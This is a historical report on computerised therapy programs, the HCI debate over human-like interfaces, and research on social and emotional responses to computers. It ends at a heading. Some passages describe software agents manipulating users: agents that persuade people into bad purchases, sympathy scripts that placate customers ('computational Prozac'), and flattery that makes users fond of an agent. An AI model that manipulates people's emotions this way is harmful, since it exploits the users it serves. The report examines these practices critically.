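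Paulette Selmi, a doctoral student in Chicago, chose cognitive-behaviour therapy for her program, MORTON. The therapy teaches depressed patients to notice and correct distorted negative thoughts. It was short, and a published manual set out its steps. MORTON could interpret very little free text, so it relied on multiple-choice questions, short case histories and homework. In one exercise, an employee thinks he can't do anything right after his boss shouts at him, and the patient chooses how the employee will feel. The boss then shouts again, but this time the employee thinks the boss has got a nerve. If the patient still chooses "depressed", the program corrects the answer and explains that different thoughts about the same event produce different feelings.

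MORTON therefore dropped ELIZA's pretence of understanding whatever a user typed, but kept the human manner. The program had a name, wrote in the first person and addressed patients by their first names, and its designers set aside part of the first session to establish rapport.

### The first controlled comparisons

Selmi's trial came out eight years after the description of the program. Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, randomly assigned volunteers with major or minor depression to the six-session program, a therapist or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved significantly more than the waiting-list group on scales of depression and negative thinking, and they did not differ from each other after treatment or two months later. Greist (1998), in *Computer Interviews for Depression Management*, adds that the trial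 had 36 patients and that the waiting-list group had returned to its original level of depression by the two-month follow-up.

The result is good evidence that the program had some effect, but much weaker evidence that it worked as well as a therapist, because a trial with about a dozen people in each group will usually miss any difference that is not very large. Selmi and Greist had also helped to develop the program. Under the 1982 plan for the trial, the human therapists were to follow a protocol similar to the computer's, so the trial compared two ways of delivering much the same treatment.

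The patients also differed from those in Colby's scarcity argument, who were in mental hospitals. The plan was to recruit people with mild to moderate depression through newspaper advertisements and to exclude anyone with psychosis.

Colby meanwhile returned to conversation. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* (1999), he described himself as a psychiatrist interested in using programs to conduct talk therapy. His commercial program, *Overcoming Depression*, ran on personal computers and combined lessons with a simulated dialogue between therapist and patient. Its advertising, quoted in a 2002 post on the forum MetaFilter, promised that users could express themselves freely in their own words. Greist reports that Colby's program was less effective than Selmi's in a randomised trial and less effective than human therapy in another trial. Wright and colleagues (2005),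 in *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, describe what is probably the second trial. They report that the software did not improve outcomes for depressed inpatients, the group closest to the one Colby had set out to help.

The program most like ELIZA was the one on sale, even though it did worst in trials. According to Wright and colleagues, Selmi's program was not in clinical use by 2005 because it used only text and nobody had updated it.

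### More patients and more doubt

Later designers tended to keep a human involved. Wright and colleagues assigned 45 patients equally to standard cognitive therapy, computer-assisted cognitive therapy, or a waiting list. In the computer-assisted version, sessions with the therapist after the first lasted 25 minutes instead of 50, and patients then worked alone with a multimedia program. Both treatments were much more effective than the waiting list, and the computer-assisted version saved almost half of the therapist's time.

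Programs for use without a therapist had more mixed results. Greist's group tested COPE, which combined booklets with automated telephone calls, on 41 people in Boston, Madison and London. About half responded, and 68 per cent of the calls came outside office hours, which supports the argument that machines can help when clinicians are unavailable. Symptoms at least halved in 72 per cent of those who made ten or more calls, against 30 per cent of those who made fewer. People who felt better may have kept calling, and without a control group the study could not show that more use brought more benefit. Symptoms at least halved in 67 per cent of participants in the United States but only 14 per cent in Britain, and Greist did not explain the difference.

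Britain nevertheless took up computerised therapy on a large scale. NICE, its health guidance body, recommended it as a first, low-intensity treatment for depression, and many public therapy services offered it. Gilbody and colleagues then tested two programs with 691 patients in general practice and found neither better than a GP's usual care (*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*, 2015). In a 2019 meta-analysis, Wright and colleagues found that such programs worked with some human support and much less well without it. This weakens the scarcity argument, because the programs helped least where nobody was there to support the patient.

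In 2017, the psychologist Alison Darcy's company launched Woebot, a chatbot that guided users through cognitive-behavioural exercises. It had a robot avatar and made no attempt to pass for human, which met the request for disclosure. Users still formed emotional connections with it, according to 99% Invisible, and 50,000 people signed up within five days.

A later trial compared Woebot with a diary app, reading material about depression and ELIZA itself. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports that the main analysis found no significant differences among the four groups. No group went untreated, so the trial cannot show whether all four helped or none did. It does suggest that the fifty years of technology separating Woebot from ELIZA added little benefit that the researchers could detect.

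### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, which composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. Researchers at Dartmouth College used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on material based on established psychotherapy practice.

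Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among people who used Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent. These figures include any improvement that would have come with time alone. The comparison group was a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), so the trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting but not how it compares with a therapist.

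Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work with Michael Heinz, made nearly the same case as Colby. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), he says that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The shortage that justified a program in 1966 also justified one in 2025. The trial cannot show whether the shortage persisted because nobody had found another solution, or because the prospect of a technical one had made finding it less urgent.

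The researchers also warned that, without a clinician's oversight, generative chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis. In *Machine as psychotherapist*, the psychotherapist Digby Tantam recalls a similar failure by the automated confessional in the film *THX 1138*. When the hero tells it that the city is falling apart, it rephrases his remark as a question while the audience watches the neighbourhood burn.

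Heinz and his colleagues distinguished Therabot from companion chatbots, which they called highly engaging but neither trained nor evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. Their profession expects a clinical trial from anyone who claims to treat an illness. Companies that sell companionship make no such claim, so that standard did not apply to the products that most resembled what Weizenbaum had feared.

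### What symptom scores leave out

A patient could recover from depression and still come to think of himself as a mere object, as Weizenbaum feared, but a depression score would show only the recovery.

The 1990 and 2005 trials used the Automatic Thoughts Questionnaire, which records negative thoughts, and the 2005 trial added the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale, which measures underlying beliefs. Patients who worked partly with the computer improved more on the attitude scale than patients on the waiting list, while patients in standard therapy did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that treatment by computer damages people's view of themselves. But both scales measure depressive thinking, and someone could score well on them while believing that he was a machine. No outcome measure in either trial was designed to detect that belief.

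A trial that did measure whether computer therapy gives patients a more mechanical idea of themselves would also have to separate the effect of the machine from that of the method. Patients in cognitive therapy learn to treat their own thoughts as errors to be caught and corrected, whether a person or a program teaches them. If Selmi's two treated groups had both developed a more mechanical idea of themselves, the treatment manual would have been the likely cause. Researchers could add a group whose therapists were free to depart from any script, and ask all patients the same questions about themselves before and after treatment. Adding these questions to a trial that was already running would cost little.

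Clinicians asked patients how they felt about the program. Greist wrote in 1998 that computers "do not form affective relationships with patients", which he considered an advantage, but he noted that some patients formed "quasi-affective relationships" with them. Therabot's users rated their bond with it as comparable to the bond people report with human therapists. Psychotherapy researchers generally take a strong bond as a good sign because it tends to accompany better outcomes, and Heinz and his colleagues reported the rating as a success, whereas Weizenbaum would have read it as evidence of harm.

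## The dispute over human-like interfaces, 1985 to 2000

By the mid-1980s, far more people used computers to write letters and keep accounts than had ever typed to a therapy program, and most of them had little training. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, disagreed about what these users should see on the screen.

Some people wanted interfaces with a character that users could talk to. Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a professor talking with Phil, a bow-tied assistant who answers questions and does some tasks without being asked. *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* (Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao, 2002) reports that HCI researchers discussed the film for years, and that some admired it while others did not.

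Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought Phil was the wrong goal. In 1982 he had coined the term direct manipulation for interfaces in which users act directly on visible objects. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) sets out three principles for such interfaces. The objects that matter stay in view. Users point or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a special syntax. Each action is small, quick and reversible, and its effect shows at once. Someone who drags a file into a wastebasket can see what happened and drag it out again, but someone who asks Phil to clear out the old files has to trust Phil to judge which files are old.

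### Shneiderman's objections

Shneiderman made his fullest early statement in the magazine *IEEE Software* in January 1993, objecting to calling computers intelligent at all, partly because he thought it made designers unambitious. He argued that a designer who sets out to build an electronic butler will stop at what butlers can do, while a good display lets people do things no human helper could. He also thought that users wanted to know what would happen when they pressed a key, and that software that adapts to its user makes this harder. People in usability studies at Maryland wanted to feel competent, and he believed most wanted to end the day thinking they had done the job themselves.

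He also worried about blame, and collected newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which he thought excused the people who had operated the machines.

His last objection was close to Weizenbaum's. He warned that anyone who blurs the difference between using a machine and dealing with a person "may end up treating people like machines", and he thought this would devalue feelings, creativity and trust. He also quoted Lewis Mumford, an old correspondent of Weizenbaum's, who wrote in 1934 that a realistic mechanical imitation of a man or an animal was the least effective kind of machine.

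Researchers could time users to test the objection that talking assistants slow people down, and Shneiderman's laboratory routinely measured learning time, speed and errors. But nobody in HCI had a comparable way to test the objection that talking software changes how people treat each other. In the published excerpts from his 1997 debates, Shneiderman gave this second objection three sentences and spent most of his time on control, predictability and performance.

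### Laurel's defence of characters

Shneiderman had already debated human-like interfaces in 1992 at CHI, the field's main conference, on a panel titled *Anthropomorphism: From Eliza to Terminator 2* (Don, Brennan and colleagues, 1992). Brenda Laurel, a designer with a background in theatre, argued in favour of them.

*In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (Laurel, 1992) argued that characters are a kind of shorthand. A character in a play has far fewer traits than a real person, but audiences infer its inner traits from its behavior, predict what it will do next, and correct themselves when they are wrong. People everywhere get plenty of practice at this, so an interface with a character can draw on a skill that even beginners have.

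This partly answers Shneiderman's point about predictability, since a well-drawn character is somewhat predictable. But users can predict a character's behavior much less precisely than a button's, which may be fine in a game and infuriating in a word processor. Laurel thought that Shneiderman liked tool-like interfaces because he worked mostly on tool-like applications, and that games and multimedia had already made the idea of the computer as a tool outdated.

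According to Laurel, Shneiderman also worried that children would not know that computer agents were only characters. She replied that children know very well that Cinderella and Super Mario are characters, and that she was less sure adults knew this about the television news presenter Ted Koppel. Trouble starts, she said, "when we don't see the mirror". Laurel's reply implies that people are protected if they know an agent is only a character, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy when using it.

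Laurel's other point is harder to dismiss, because a rule about the style of an interface doesn't control what people do with it. She had once suggested that a games company base a children's product on "Hansel and Gretel", and its representative refused because of a rule against representing death in products for children. The same company had made its fortune from flight simulators and action games in which children killed huge numbers of enemies, mostly through direct manipulation.

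The sides met again at CHI in 1995, where Shneiderman debated the Stanford communication researcher Clifford Nass, among others. In their abstract, Streeter, Kiesler and colleagues (1995) wrote that some panellists would argue that social characteristics could make an interface more likeable in the right circumstances. Others would argue that the data had repeatedly shown that users avoid social interfaces, as they had avoided talking cars and cash machines. Both sides were now asking what users liked, so if users liked a character, that would count in its favour.

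### Shneiderman and Maes

Pattie Maes, who founded and directed the Software Agents Group at MIT's Media Laboratory, thought direct manipulation was reaching its limits. She and Shneiderman debated the question in public in January and March 1997. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) contains the written positions for the second debate. Maes pointed to video recorders around the world that blinked 12:00 because their owners could not set the clock. She argued that such people would have to delegate tasks to agents if they were going to use computer networks, and that agents would give almost anyone the support staff that only a few privileged people had.

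*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a set of excerpts from the debates, includes Maes's description of software agents. She said that an agent knows its user's habits, acts on its own initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. Her group's system Kasbah let people create agents that bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell one to sell a U2 album, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. Maes compared using an agent with taking a car to a mechanic. She would not want to repair the engine herself, even if her car had a perfect interface for doing it.

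Shneiderman, who had spoken first, made his case with data displays. One plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland as dots, by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken much longer. Some dots formed odd lines, which he and his colleagues first took for a bug. When they clicked on them, they found young people from one county who had all come in on the same day for possessing narcotics, after a series of drug busts. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

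Maes, who favoured software agents, said that Shneiderman's methods suited professionals with well-organised data, but that nobody could lay out the whole World Wide Web that way. However, the conference announcement *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (CHI 97, 1997) described successful agents as "very rare today".

By the end of their debate, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes had moved a long way towards each other. Maes called it a misconception that agents need a human form. Shneiderman then read out an old passage in which she had written that agents would appear on the screen as living entities with facial expressions, and he welcomed "the new Pattie". He also conceded "half a point" to her, accepting adaptive software under the surface, as in a car engine, so long as the driver could still predict what the pedals would do. Maes answered that the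 old passage came from separate work on synthetic characters, but agreed that the agents in the most successful interfaces so far were "pretty much invisible".

So Maes, the best-known advocate of agents, was willing to give up the face, which was most of what Shneiderman had asked for. But both were discussing tasks such as finding a film, selling a CD or searching records. Shneiderman judged interfaces by speed, errors and how well people remembered them, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. Maes had deliberately chosen applications in which a mistake would do little harm. Neither discussed people who want to talk to a character for the sake of talking, as many of ELIZA's users had, and it is hard to say what benchmark task would suit that use.

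One member of the audience came close to raising this. He said research at Stanford had shown that you cannot stop people from treating a talking computer as a person, and asked what both speakers would do once speech became practical. Shneiderman answered that speech was slow and that speaking commands uses more short-term memory than pointing, so speech would remain useful only in niches. Maes mostly agreed. They may have been right about commands, but neither answered the question about how people respond to a talking computer.

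### Microsoft Bob

Shneiderman also argued that the public had rejected talking cars, talking vending machines, a cash machine called Tillie the Teller and a postal kiosk called Postal Buddy. CHI 98's announcement of his opening address, *The HAL 9000 is a Bad Idea* (1998), called human-like interfaces "resounding commercial failures". A list like this is weak evidence by itself, because most new products fail. A fair test would also count the kiosks and gadgets without a personality that failed in the same years.

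Microsoft Bob became the most famous item on the list. The idea came largely from Karen Fries, a Microsoft program manager who had majored in psychology. She told the *Los Angeles Times* (1995) that it was awful to watch beginners fail to write a letter on a computer and blame themselves. According to Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010), when she and her colleague Barry Linnett showed focus groups an animated duck that gave instructions, one man grabbed her arm and told her to forget the manuals and give him the duck.

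Experiments by Nass and his Stanford colleague Byron Reeves had found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers. The two gave Microsoft a talk in December 1992. As Reeves recalled in Stanford News Service's *Social science research influences computer product design*, they advised the company to make the product "social and natural". People are good at conversation and at reading faces, so software that used those skills might not need a manual. Nass and Reeves became consultants to Microsoft. In *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky mentions a 1994 paper, "Seductive interfaces", that Fries wrote with them.

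Bob replaced the Windows desktop with cartoon rooms and gave each user a guide, such as a dog, a rabbit or a guitar-playing rat. Microsoft tested the guides against about 200 social rules that Nass and Reeves had identified. Winograd's *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob* describes how the wording of messages also depended on the guide. Hopper the bunny might gently suggest saving a file before quitting, while Ruby the parrot squawked that the user had forgotten to save it.

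Bill Gates presented Microsoft Bob in January 1995 as the first of a new kind of interface, and it went on sale on 31 March for $99. Shops sold only about 58,000 copies, and Microsoft dropped it early in 1996.

Nobody has established why Bob failed, but Technologizer collected several explanations. Gates blamed the hardware, since Bob needed eight megabytes of memory, twice what a typical home computer had. One of Bob's managers thought Microsoft had talked too much about the interface and too little about what the program did. Nass said that the first versions of radically new things are "usually atrocious". Reviewers found the characters babyish. Five months after Bob came out, Windows 95 made simplified front ends like it largely unnecessary. With so many possible causes, Bob's failure is weak evidence about whether people dislike software characters as such.

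Microsoft had also heard criticism from its own staff. Tandy Trower, who had founded its interface design team, gave Fries and Gates a list of problems before the launch. In *Bob and Beyond*, Trower (2010) says that Gates listened but left the decision to the product team.

### The Office Assistant

The Office team then used Bob's code for the Office Assistant, introduced in Office 97 and usually shown as a paperclip, Clippy. The Assistant was both a program that anticipates what users want and a character with a face, two ideas that Maes and Shneiderman were trying to separate at the time. According to Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, it used a statistical model of commands to guess what help a user needed. If someone clicked Print, cancelled, and clicked Print again, it was meant to suggest help with printing. Users could also type questions in their own words, at a time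 when most searches needed an exact match.

People remember the Office Assistant for how it behaved. Trower says that when someone first used Office, the character blocked the program until the user acknowledged it. After that it kept appearing uninvited. Most of the characters danced whenever the user saved a file, and one called Genius, which looked like Einstein, sneezed when the user asked it to leave. Nass told RGB Filter that people hated Clippy with a vehemence they usually reserve for someone like Stalin, because it broke every social rule imaginable. An offer to help with a letter was fine the first time, but not the twentieth.

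Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016). Computerwoche reports that Microsoft used the change to advertise Office XP, with an anti-Clippy website that drew some 22 million page views. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) dates the Assistant's time in Office from 1996 to 2006. Technologizer observed in 2010 that no other major technology company had succeeded with anything similar.

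For about ten years, therefore, mainstream office software did what Shneiderman had asked, and by the standard set at the start of this report, Microsoft had adopted his request. He can take only part of the credit. He had published his objections and repeated them at conferences before Office 97 came out, but Microsoft changed course only after customers complained.

Microsoft's advisers also drew a different lesson from his. Trower and Nass both thought that the company's on-screen characters behaved badly and that the remedy was to make them behave better. Nass says that his group made Clippy lovable, without any fundamental change to the software, by having it side with the user against Microsoft. Even a man who had declared that he hated Clippy called the revised version supportive. Microsoft did not adopt the idea.

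The evidence for this is a handful of delighted remarks quoted by the man who devised the fix, and people might have tired of the new Clippy too. Still, it suggests that their dislike of the paperclip was not very strong. If a few lines of flattery could turn dislike into affection, the annoyance was a fault in one design, which a company could correct without making the assistant any better at helping people.

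### What the experiments found

Shneiderman ended his side of a 1997 debate with a plea to other researchers: "Please, please, please do your studies". Five years later, Catrambone and colleagues reviewed the research and found few studies, with mixed results.

In one experiment, people rated a three-dimensional human figure as more intelligent if it blinked. In another, conversations went better by the researchers' measures when the computer showed a face, but the face demanded more effort and sometimes distracted people. Walker, Sproull and Subramani found that people questioned by a talking face spent longer on a questionnaire, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than people who read the questions as text. Another researcher had people play poker against characters ranging from a realistic human image to a dog, and found that their opinion of a character depended strongly on how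 competent it seemed. Dehn and van Mulken reviewed this research and found some benefits for users' attitudes, but less convincing evidence of any effect on what users did. Many of the experiments were too badly confounded to settle the dispute.

Catrambone and colleagues ran an experiment that varied whether the agent looked lifelike or like an icon, and whether people used it to carry out procedures or to discuss their opinions. Appearance had little effect on how people perceived the agent, but the task had a large effect.

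These results do not support the claim that data had repeatedly shown users avoiding social interfaces. The task also limits what anyone can conclude from Tillie the Teller or Clippy. People wanted cash or a finished letter, and the character got in their way, whereas someone who comes to a program for company wants the character itself. The studies, as Catrambone and colleagues describe them, measured attention, mistakes and opinions, but not whether people grew attached.

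### An agent that works

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and well-known writer on design, considered which objections to agents would remain if agents became good. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997), he warned that a human face and smooth speech lead people to expect human understanding, which no agent of the time had. He also mentioned people who thought it immoral to make a machine look human. He thought that "as long as there is no deception, there is no moral problem", but he wanted designers to offer an alternative to anyone who would rather not have the human form. Honest labelling and an off switch would have satisfied him. Neither is difficult to provide, though Clippy's makers were slow to add an off switch.

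Three years later, at a conference on autonomous agents in Barcelona, *Put Your Best Face Forward* (2000) argued almost the reverse, that the danger grows as the agent improves. Heckman and Wobbrock, a lawyer and a computer scientist from Stanford, were writing about online shops, where four companies were already selling human-like agents as sales staff. People are already inclined to personify machines, trust specialists and form relationships, and movement, gesture, speech, apparent emotion and a consistent personality each add to the illusion of life. A convincing agent could therefore talk people into bad purchases more easily than a clumsy one.

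Heckman and Wobbrock then asked who would be liable for the harm. Under American law, fraud requires a calculated effort to deceive. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that whoever scripted the agent should have known it would mislead people. Innocent misrepresentation is easier to prove, because the designer's state of mind does not matter. Courts might hold the original designers liable along with the shop that configured the agent, since designers are best placed to foresee the harm, prevent it and spread its cost. Heckman and Wobbrock cited recent lawsuits against tobacco and firearms manufacturers as a sign of where the law might go, but the California Supreme Court overturned the firearms decision in 2001.

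Heckman and Wobbrock's best example is an imaginary agent called Astrology Ally. It remembers a user's name, birthday, likes and important events, and the user becomes fond of it. Then the website charges for investment advice based on astrology, the user loses a lot of money, and the designers have to explain why they scripted the agent to give advice without any expertise. Until it gives investment advice, Ally is close to the companion products that companies now sell. But the legal argument requires a false statement and a loss. If Ally sold only companionship, the user might be just as attached and would have much less to sue over. Heckman and Wobbrock said the harm might be emotional and asked whether people could become addicted to such relationships, but they built their legal case around money.

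They offered designers five rules:

- Make agents transparent, so that users have some idea of what an agent knows about them and why it acts.
- Make them humble. An agent should admit what it cannot do, and should not copy ELIZA's trick of turning an unanswerable question back on the user.
- Avoid unnecessary realism.
- Think hard before using an agent to persuade.
- Put users' goals and safety ahead of the illusion of life.

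Weizenbaum had asked for the second rule in 1967, when he rewrote ELIZA to reveal its misunderstandings. Heckman and Wobbrock admitted that the rules would be of limited use in the long run, and wanted designers to examine their motives for every feature. They predicted that agents would succeed commercially by helping users, not by "manipulating emotional attachment". They gave little support for this, and their paper contained evidence against it. Owners of Tamagotchi, the virtual pets from Japan, had already filled online graveyards with eulogies for their pets.

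The critics of human-like software had arguments that applied even to agents people liked. Shneiderman had published one in 1993, and Heckman and Wobbrock published another in 2000. But companies had acted on a different complaint, that the characters were irritating, and this no longer applied once someone built a character that did not irritate people.

In January 2014, Shneiderman was still relying on the market to reject human-like interfaces. In *Guest Post* (Shneiderman, 2014), a review of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system, he wrote that consumer rejection of human-like technology "has been consistent for the past half century". He again listed Tillie, Postal Buddy and Clippy, and predicted that newer versions would disappear too. The colleague who hosted the review on a blog was doubtful. United Airlines had kept a character called Alex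 on its website for at least a year and a half, and Apple had not removed its voice assistant, Siri.

The same review contains a better argument. Samantha turns out to be carrying on 641 loving conversations at once, and Shneiderman wrote that human relationships depend on physical presence, exclusivity and full disclosure, none of which she can offer. That objection holds however pleasant and competent she is, so it applies equally to a product that millions of people love. He did not turn it into a demand on designers, and he had little reason to if he expected such products to disappear anyway.

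## How researchers turned the warning into a design method, 1994 to 2010

Weizenbaum was alarmed that ordinary people confided in a program that could not understand them. During the 1990s, several researchers began to treat this response as something designers could use. They measured it, wrote rules for producing it and built programs that followed the rules.

### A computer that asked how it had done

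Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, the Stanford researchers who advised Microsoft on Bob, laid the groundwork for this design method. "Computers Are Social Actors", which Nass published with Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber in 1994, argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass extended the claim to television and other media, and shortened it to "media equal real life".

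The researchers looked up a published finding about how people treat one another, for instance that people like those who praise them. They replaced the person giving the praise with a computer, both in the statement of the finding and in the original experiment, and then ran the experiment again.

Another of these findings is that people give kinder answers to someone who asks about himself than to a third party who asks about him. Ed Koch, a mayor of New York, liked to ask voters "How am I doing?", and few would have told him to his face that he was doing badly, though more might have told a pollster.

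To test this with a machine, Reeves and Nass sat twenty-two people, one at a time, in front of a NeXT computer that displayed only text and buttons. It taught them twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, they clicked to show how much they already knew. They believed the computer would choose further facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then tested them, marked their answers, and told them that it had done a great job. Half of them rated its performance on the same machine, while the other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room.

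People who stayed at the first computer rated it higher on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives, including "competent" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less, as polite answers tend to. Reeves and Nass found the same pattern when the comparison group gave its ratings on paper, and again when the tutor spoke aloud. All the participants used computers every day, and many wrote programs. When the researchers explained the prediction afterwards, every participant denied that they would change an answer to be polite to a computer.

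Weizenbaum could have cited this experiment to support his warning. It had a comparison group, which his stories about ELIZA lacked, and the tutor was even less like a person than DOCTOR. Reeves and Nass agreed with him that the response was not confined to naive people, and wrote that "thinking will not make it go away". But they did not consider it a delusion, because nobody in their studies believed anything false about the machine. They thought human brains had evolved in a world where anything that acted socially was a person, and still reacted as if that were true.

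They advised designers to make programs polite, because users who treat a program as company, whatever its maker intends, will also take offence when it is rude. A character on the screen should say hello and goodbye. In one project, a bug made a character vanish, and users thought it had left because it was angry. The program should also offer to replace a character from time to time, because people feel rude asking. Nass and Reeves (1997) promised over 100 such guidelines in their conference tutorial, *Social and Natural Interfaces*, where one of the topics was "When should computers flatter a user?" Industry helped to fund their research consortium.

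They did not ignore criticism. They promised to end the tutorial by discussing when social interfaces might be undesirable, and they hoped the book would help critics of media as well as designers. One of their rules even concerns a harm that a likeable program can do. It advises companies never to let a product ask users for their opinion of it, because the answers will be too kind. But this was advice on product testing, so it protects the manufacturer from a false impression and does nothing for the user.

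### Doubts about the experiment

In a review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish, then at Apple's research laboratories, did not dispute the results but doubted that they supported the conclusion. He wrote that someone who angrily throws away a newspaper is not treating it as a person. He thought that Reeves and Nass underestimated the people they studied, and borrowed a phrase from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had criticised theories that make a person a "judgmental dope". Dourish added that most people had seemed to regard Microsoft Bob as an insult to their intelligence, which did not surprise him. Part of his objection also applies to Weizenbaum, who wrote about users as people who could not help themselves.

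Nobody repeated the politeness experiment closely for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts with 132 people at a Dutch university. CASA stands for "computers are social actors". In the version that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994, which had ten people per group, participants rated the tutor 5.6 on average when it asked about itself and 4.5 when another computer asked. Heyselaar's participants rated it 5.7 in both cases.

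Heyselaar concluded that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. She also noted that people today may assume that all computers are connected, so they may have been polite to both computers. More simply, the effect may never have been as large as it looked, because studies with ten people per group often exaggerate effects. A replication three decades later cannot show whether the effect faded or was weak from the start.

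Other researchers had found limits much sooner. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, reported that people are not polite towards small computers. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had people discuss a problem by text chat with a program that gave scripted replies. The half who were told that their partner was human wrote more than the other half, and used over four times as much language concerned with the relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

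Together these studies count against the claim that people treat computers the same way they treat each other. A company that sells companionship does not need a claim that strong, because a customer can grow fond of a program while treating friends quite differently. Researchers still respect the original idea. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots because they are still new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls the original idea a useful theoretical anchor.

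### A program that apologised

At MIT's Media Laboratory, Rosalind Picard wanted computers to deal with emotion directly. In her report *Affective Computing*, which she followed with a book of the same name in 1997, she defined the subject as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". But in *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), she accepted that some machines are useful as rigid tools and that designers should leave them that way.

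Her student Jonathan Klein built a program to calm people whom a computer had frustrated. They tested it with Youngme Moon, who had worked with Nass at Stanford. For *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999), Klein, Moon and Picard told 70 people that they were testing a new web-based game and could win $100. Everyone played for five minutes. For half of them, the character froze nine times while the clock ran on, as if the network were slow. The researchers had scripted these delays and put three of them in the last minute.

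Each player then answered questions on the screen, in one of three versions. One version ignored their feelings, and another invited them to describe the problem and how they felt. The third invited the same description and responded to it. If a player reported being very frustrated, the program might print, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." It asked whether that was right, said how lousy this must feel, and apologised for the computer's part in it. DOCTOR had also repeated people's feelings back to them. In asking whether it had understood correctly, the program resembled the version of ELIZA that Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 to expose its own misunderstandings.

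Everyone then played the game again without delays. The researchers had deliberately made it dull, and players could stop after three minutes or continue for up to twenty. Those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than those in either other group. Klein and colleagues concluded that the program had relieved these players' frustration.

There are two reasons to doubt this. Klein's thesis reports that the three groups did not differ significantly in how frustrated or satisfied they said they felt. Sympathy also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen, who had much less frustration to relieve. The firmest result is that a few sentences of sympathy kept people playing a boring game for longer. Companies now call playing time an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product, but the study treated it as evidence that users felt better.

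### Klein's case against his own program

In his master's thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration*, Klein (1998) wrote one of the most thorough critiques of such programs, a critique of his own program. Nass and the sociologist Sherry Turkle were among the thesis's listed readers.

In a chapter on commercial uses, Klein suggested that Microsoft could have put such a program into its repairs for Windows NT, so that angry customers would receive an apology while the software installed. He expected customers to like a faulty product better with the program than without it.

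In the next chapter he explained that frustration gives people the energy to complain and demand their money back. A program that soothes them too early is a kind of "computational Prozac", which helps the manufacturer at the customer's expense. Governments might soothe angry voters in the same way, and children whose toys comforted them might never learn to manage their feelings with other people. Klein also wrote that a program that could work on people without their suspecting it would allow "a kind of mind control", and admitted that his own experiment had apparently involved such a deception. He concluded that some of the implications were positive but many more were negative.

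He replied to these objections that pets comfort people without understanding them, and that therapists sometimes only look as if they are listening, yet their patients still feel better. He also argued that customers would eventually see through a company that kept apologising and never fixed anything.

None of these settles the matter. No manufacturer decides what a dog should express to keep its owner loyal. A therapist whose mind wanders fails in a duty, whereas the program works as intended when it expresses sympathy it does not have. Klein himself undermined the point about customers, because he thought better programs might delay customers' disillusionment almost indefinitely.

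Klein, Picard and Riseberg wrote in a related paper, *Support for Human Emotional Needs in Human-Computer Interaction*, that technology should never replace contact between people but might "fill in gaps". Kenneth Colby had justified his therapy program in much the same way in 1966. Whether a product stays within this limit depends on how people use it after it leaves the laboratory, which its designers do not control.

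Klein also suggested that future research test whether such a program would work as well if it said plainly that it could not feel anything. Weizenbaum had proposed a similar experiment in 1966 but never ran it. With an answer, designers would have known how much effectiveness, if any, a program would lose by being honest.

Few of these doubts reached people who did not read the thesis. The two-page conference paper contains none of them and ends with the question of how computers can best respond to users' emotions. Klein and colleagues discussed misuse and abuse, alongside the benefits, in a longer journal version. But other researchers needed only the study's result to build on it.

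### An adviser that made small talk

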